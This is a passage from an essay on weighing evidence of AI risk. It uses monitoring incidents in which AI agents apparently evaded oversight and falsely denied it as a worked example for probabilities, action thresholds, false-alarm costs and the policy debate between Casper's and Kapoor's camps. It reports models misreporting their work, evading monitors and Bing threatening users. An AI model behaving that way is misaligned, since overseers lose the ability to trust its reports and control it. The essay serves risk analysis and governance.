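| 5 | 1.05 |
| 6 | 5.2 |
| 7 | 26 |

With these figures, two cases would be strong evidence that the models are harmless, and seven would be strong evidence that they aren't. ABC News didn't report the number of tasks or the expected rate of mistakes, so nobody can tell from the news which row applies. Agents that evade monitoring may also be harder to catch. If the monitors missed half of the cases caused by a real tendency, two detected cases would favour harmless models by only about three to one.

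The false denial is some evidence of a tendency to evade oversight, since such a tendency would make a false denial more likely. But models also misreport their work for reasons unrelated to evading oversight. News coverage of the incidents adds no evidence because the stories come from the same OpenAI report, and counting each one separately would inflate the result. This example uses a likelihood ratio of 3, which is a guess. A base rate of 5 per cent means odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying by 3 gives 3 to 19, or a probability of about 14 per cent.

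### Choosing a response

The action threshold for each response is its cost divided by the loss it would prevent, which gives the probability of danger above which the response is worth taking. Each row in the table adds a response to those above it, and its threshold applies only to that added step. The figures are invented, in millions of dollars, and assume a loss of $1 billion if the danger is real and nobody responds. An agreed trigger is an advance commitment to take a stated action if a stated finding is made.

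| Step added | Extra cost | Extra loss prevented if the danger is real | Worth adding above | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More measurement, such as searching logs | 1 | 100 | 1 per cent | Nothing to undo |
| Reporting incidents to an outside body | 1 | 50 | 2 per cent | Yes, though published reports stay public |
| Agreed triggers | 2 | 50 | 4 per cent | Yes, until one takes effect |
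| Limits on where agents may work | 40 | 400 | 10 per cent | Yes, if they have an end date |
| A pause in training | 80 | 200 | 40 per cent | Training can restart, but the time is lost |

At 14 per cent, the company should do everything except pause. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Probability after the signal | Strongest step worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 per cent | Limits |
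| Base rate of 1 per cent | 3 per cent | Incident reporting |
| Base rate of 20 per cent | 43 per cent | Pause |
| Weak signal (ratio of 1.2) | 6 per cent | Agreed triggers |
| Strong signal (ratio of 20) | 51 per cent | Pause |
| Limits cost 60, because agents are needed for urgent work | 14 per cent | Agreed triggers |
| Pause costs 25, because it is short | 14 per cent | Pause |

Measurement and incident reporting are worth doing in every row, so people who disagree about the base rate can still agree on those. The choice between limits and a pause depends on the base rate, the size of the loss, the costs and what rival companies would do. If the loss were $10 billion and the costs stayed the same, the threshold for a pause would fall to 4 per cent, and a pause would be right in every row except the one with the 1 per cent base rate. If rival companies would carry on and cause half of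 the harm that the pause was meant to prevent, the threshold for a pause would double. People may therefore disagree about a pause even when they agree about what the incident shows.

Whether a step can be undone matters as much as its price. Suppose the limits cost 40 over a full year, and any harm would be spread evenly over that year. Suppose also, optimistically, that four weeks of measurement would settle whether the danger is real. The company has three options, with the following expected net benefits.

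| Option | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|
| Impose the limits for a year without reviewing them | 15 |
| Wait four weeks, then impose them only if the danger is real | 45 |
| Impose them now and lift them after four weeks if it isn't | 46 |

Most of the gain comes from the review. Waiting four weeks is nearly as good as acting at once here because little harm would occur in that time. If the harm came mostly in the first month, waiting could be the worst of the three options, while limits with a review would still be worth 46. Limits that nobody revisits keep costing money even when the danger turns out not to be real. President Ford's swine flu programme had this defect because officials set no date for reconsidering it.

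### Why simply worrying more is a mistake

People who believe that societies underreact can count the same evidence twice if they raise every estimate of danger by the same factor. Suppose two officials both triple the odds to correct for complacency. The first starts with the mainstream estimate of 1 per cent, which rises to 3 per cent. The second has spent years reading about missed warnings and already puts the probability at 20 per cent. Her estimate rises to 43 per cent, which is enough to justify a pause before any agent has misbehaved, even though the 20 per cent already took those missed warnings into account.

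The history also doesn't support tripling the odds for the first official. The forecasts of harm in the five cases were too low about as often as they were too high. The consistent error was in timing, and raising the probability is a poor way to correct that. If a company takes 54 days to notice a breach, more worried staff won't shorten the delay unless somebody checks the logs sooner.

A targeted correction changes an estimate only where there is evidence that such estimates err in one direction, and only for people who share the error. Someone who relies on forecasters' estimates of AI test scores should raise them, because they have mostly been too low. Estimates of when AI will replace a whole occupation should be moved later. For detection and reporting, the correction is a deadline, such as a requirement to search the previous day's logs every morning or to tell an affected government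 within 72 hours.

Another correction applies to how strong a signal feels. In card experiments by Augenblick and colleagues, people made too much of weak evidence and too little of strong evidence. By their formula, an average participant's impression of 1.2 corresponds to a true ratio of about 1.13, an impression of 3 to about 3.8, and an impression of 8 to about 22. So a worrying anecdote deserves a little less weight than it seems to, and a decisive test result deserves far more. These numbers may not carry over from cards to AI. The correction also doesn't apply to a ratio worked out from counts, as in the monitoring example.

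### What false alarms cost

Responding to a danger that turns out not to exist costs money and may make people less willing to heed the next warning. Tornado warnings are a good place to look for the second effect, because American forecasters issue thousands of them and about three-quarters are false alarms.

Studies of tornado warnings in the United States conflict on whether false alarms weaken people's response to later warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed between 12 and 29 per cent more people in areas where the share of recent warnings that had been false was one standard deviation higher, a typical amount of variation between areas. Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) surveyed residents and found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter, although residents' impressions of the false alarm rate did not match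 the actual rate. But JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019), who surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, found that a county's false alarm rate did not predict whether people took shelter. Their respondents also thought the warnings were more accurate than they were.

Casualties are more reliable evidence than survey answers about behavior, so the effect is probably real, at least for tornadoes. Still, areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways, such as having storms that are harder to forecast. Studies of hurricanes suggest a smaller effect. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) asked South Carolina residents about two hurricanes in 1996 that had led to evacuation orders but then missed the state, and found that the false alarms had little influence on whether people evacuated.

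The wording of a warning seems to matter too. In an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015), participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference, but stating the probability of frost improved participants' decisions and their willingness to follow the advice. Mackie, whose briefing also recommends including uncertainty in every warning, compares a sound warning to fire insurance, which isn't wasted just because the house didn't burn down. When Hurricane Sandy approached in 2012, American forecasters feared that people had stopped listening and asked anyone who thought the storm was over-hyped to err on the side of caution.

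To include these findings in the calculation, suppose a needless limit on agents makes people 5 percentage points less likely to comply with the next one. If the next limit has a 14 per cent chance of being needed, and would then prevent a loss of 400, the expected loss from the false alarm is 0.05 × 0.14 × 400, or about 3, compared with 40 from the limits themselves. One false alarm should therefore rarely change the decision. Ten false alarms that together halved compliance would cause an expected loss of about 28, so repeated weak alarms are a much bigger problem than a single mistake. The effect may be worse for AI than for weather, because a family that doubts a tornado warning can look at the sky, while almost nobody outside an AI company can check whether its model is dangerous.

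Warnings can also do harm by leading people to stop something they would be better off continuing. Robinson, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2019), in *Efficient Warnings, Not “Wolf or Puppy” Warnings*, divide the audience by whether they would be better off stopping and whether they do stop. Their example of someone who is worse off for stopping is a person who gives up all fish because some kinds contain mercury. Suppose 1,000 firms use an AI agent, and 100 of them would each gain 50 by stopping, while the other 900 would each lose 10. If a vague warning leads 80 of the first group and 360 of the second to stop, the firms gain 4,000 and lose 3,600 in total. A warning that named the risky setting might lead the same 80 firms to stop but only 45 of the others, for a net gain of 3,550 instead of 400. Robinson and colleagues also count the anxiety of people who carry on as a harm, but expect it to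 be small.

### Acting before the evidence is in

A government faces a harder version of the same choice, because its rules bind everyone and are difficult to repeal. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Acting too early can entrench rules that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. The UN's scientific panel on AI said much the same in July, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

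Bengio and colleagues recommend no policies, and their report's writers and advisers disagree about what to do. Stephen Casper, one of the writers, had already argued against waiting. Two other writers, Rishi Bommasani and Sayash Kapoor, put more weight on resilience, as does Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser.

The argument for acting now depends on the kind of rule. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because such rules produce the missing evidence.

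They list 15 measures of the second kind, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, whistleblower protection, documented shutdown procedures and incident reporting. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had nine of the 15 in full and five in part. Britain and the United States each had only one in full, a government institute that studies AI safety. The laws have changed since then, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the count.

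Casper and colleagues also think the evidence leans towards reassurance. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Lawyers advise firms not to write down dangers because a court might later read the records, so fewer records will exist unless the law requires them. Researchers study easily measured harms first. A system can also work well until it fails, as the space shuttle Challenger did for nine flights before it exploded.

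Casper and colleagues were criticizing an article by 17 researchers, including Bommasani, which said that "highly committal" policy should meet a high standard of evidence. They point out that five of the 17 had industry positions the article did not disclose. Readers should have known that, but it doesn't refute the argument. The action threshold also implies that the standard of evidence should rise with the commitment, since costlier steps need a higher probability. So the two groups disagree less than the tone suggests.

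The strongest objection to Casper and colleagues' position is that process rules cost more than they seem to. They require staff on both sides, which small developers can least afford, and reports that nobody reads waste money. Reporting also produces many weak signals, the kind of evidence people overreact to. Casper and colleagues answer that process rules are less burdensome than substantive ones and that the leading companies have already promised to do the most expensive parts. That seems right for the largest companies but less certain for smaller ones. In response to the worry that reporting will lead to stricter rules, they say this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers. Publishing counts and rates, not just striking cases, would help limit overreaction to weak signals.

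Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), expect AI to keep improving quickly and capable models to stay widely available. They therefore want many defences in addition to training models to behave well, and call society's resilience the most neglected defence. They agree that slowing change can buy time, but not that existing institutions should be preserved for their own sake. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that safety concerns already slow AI's spread into high-stakes work.

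A large advantage of resilience is that its value depends less on the probability of any single danger. Suppose better backups and faster security repairs cost 20 and would save 200 in any of five emergencies. If each emergency has a 2 per cent chance, the expected saving is 5 × 0.02 × 200 = 20, so the spending breaks even. A measure with the same cost and saving that helped in only one emergency would break even only if that emergency had a 10 per cent chance. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026), in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, make a related case for reducing weaknesses, keeping harm from spreading and staying able to adapt, because probabilities for new AI risks are hard to estimate.

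Casper's side can reasonably answer that defenders need to know what they are defending against, and that much of this information is inside the companies. Australia's health officials could not repair a breach that OpenAI had not yet noticed. Slow adoption of AI would also offer little protection here, because the monitoring incidents and the Medicare breach both involved agents that a company was using internally. Some harms may also develop faster than any institution can adapt. Kapoor's side can reply that rules have the same problem, because they take years to pass, and that a hospital with good backups is safer whatever causes the failure.

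In practice, much of the disagreement is about emphasis. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025), written with people who expect superintelligence soon, finds that both camps support transparency from developers, independent audits and governments that can track the industry. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also asks policymakers for reporting systems that generate evidence.

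A more urgent objection to seeking information first and binding rules later is that there may not be time for both. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* notes that Amodei, the head of Anthropic, recommends starting with transparency laws, partly because overly prescriptive ones could become "safety theater". Yet he also thinks powerful AI may be only one or two years away, and governments rarely finish two rounds of legislation in that time. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress on global rules may be politically possible only after a crisis.

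Agreeing on triggers in advance partly solves this problem, because a legislature can pass the strict rule now and have it take effect only if the evidence arrives. With the invented figures for the monitoring example and a 5 per cent base rate, six cases in a month would raise the probability to 22 per cent, enough for limits, and seven would raise it to 58 per cent, enough for a pause. If the models were harmless, the limits would come into force needlessly about once every five years. If the danger were real, they would have a 93 per cent chance of being triggered in any given month. A regulator could publish both rates beforehand, so that critics could debate them before an incident rather than question the company's motives afterwards. The scheme works only if somebody other than the company counts the cases and the agents can't switch off the counter.
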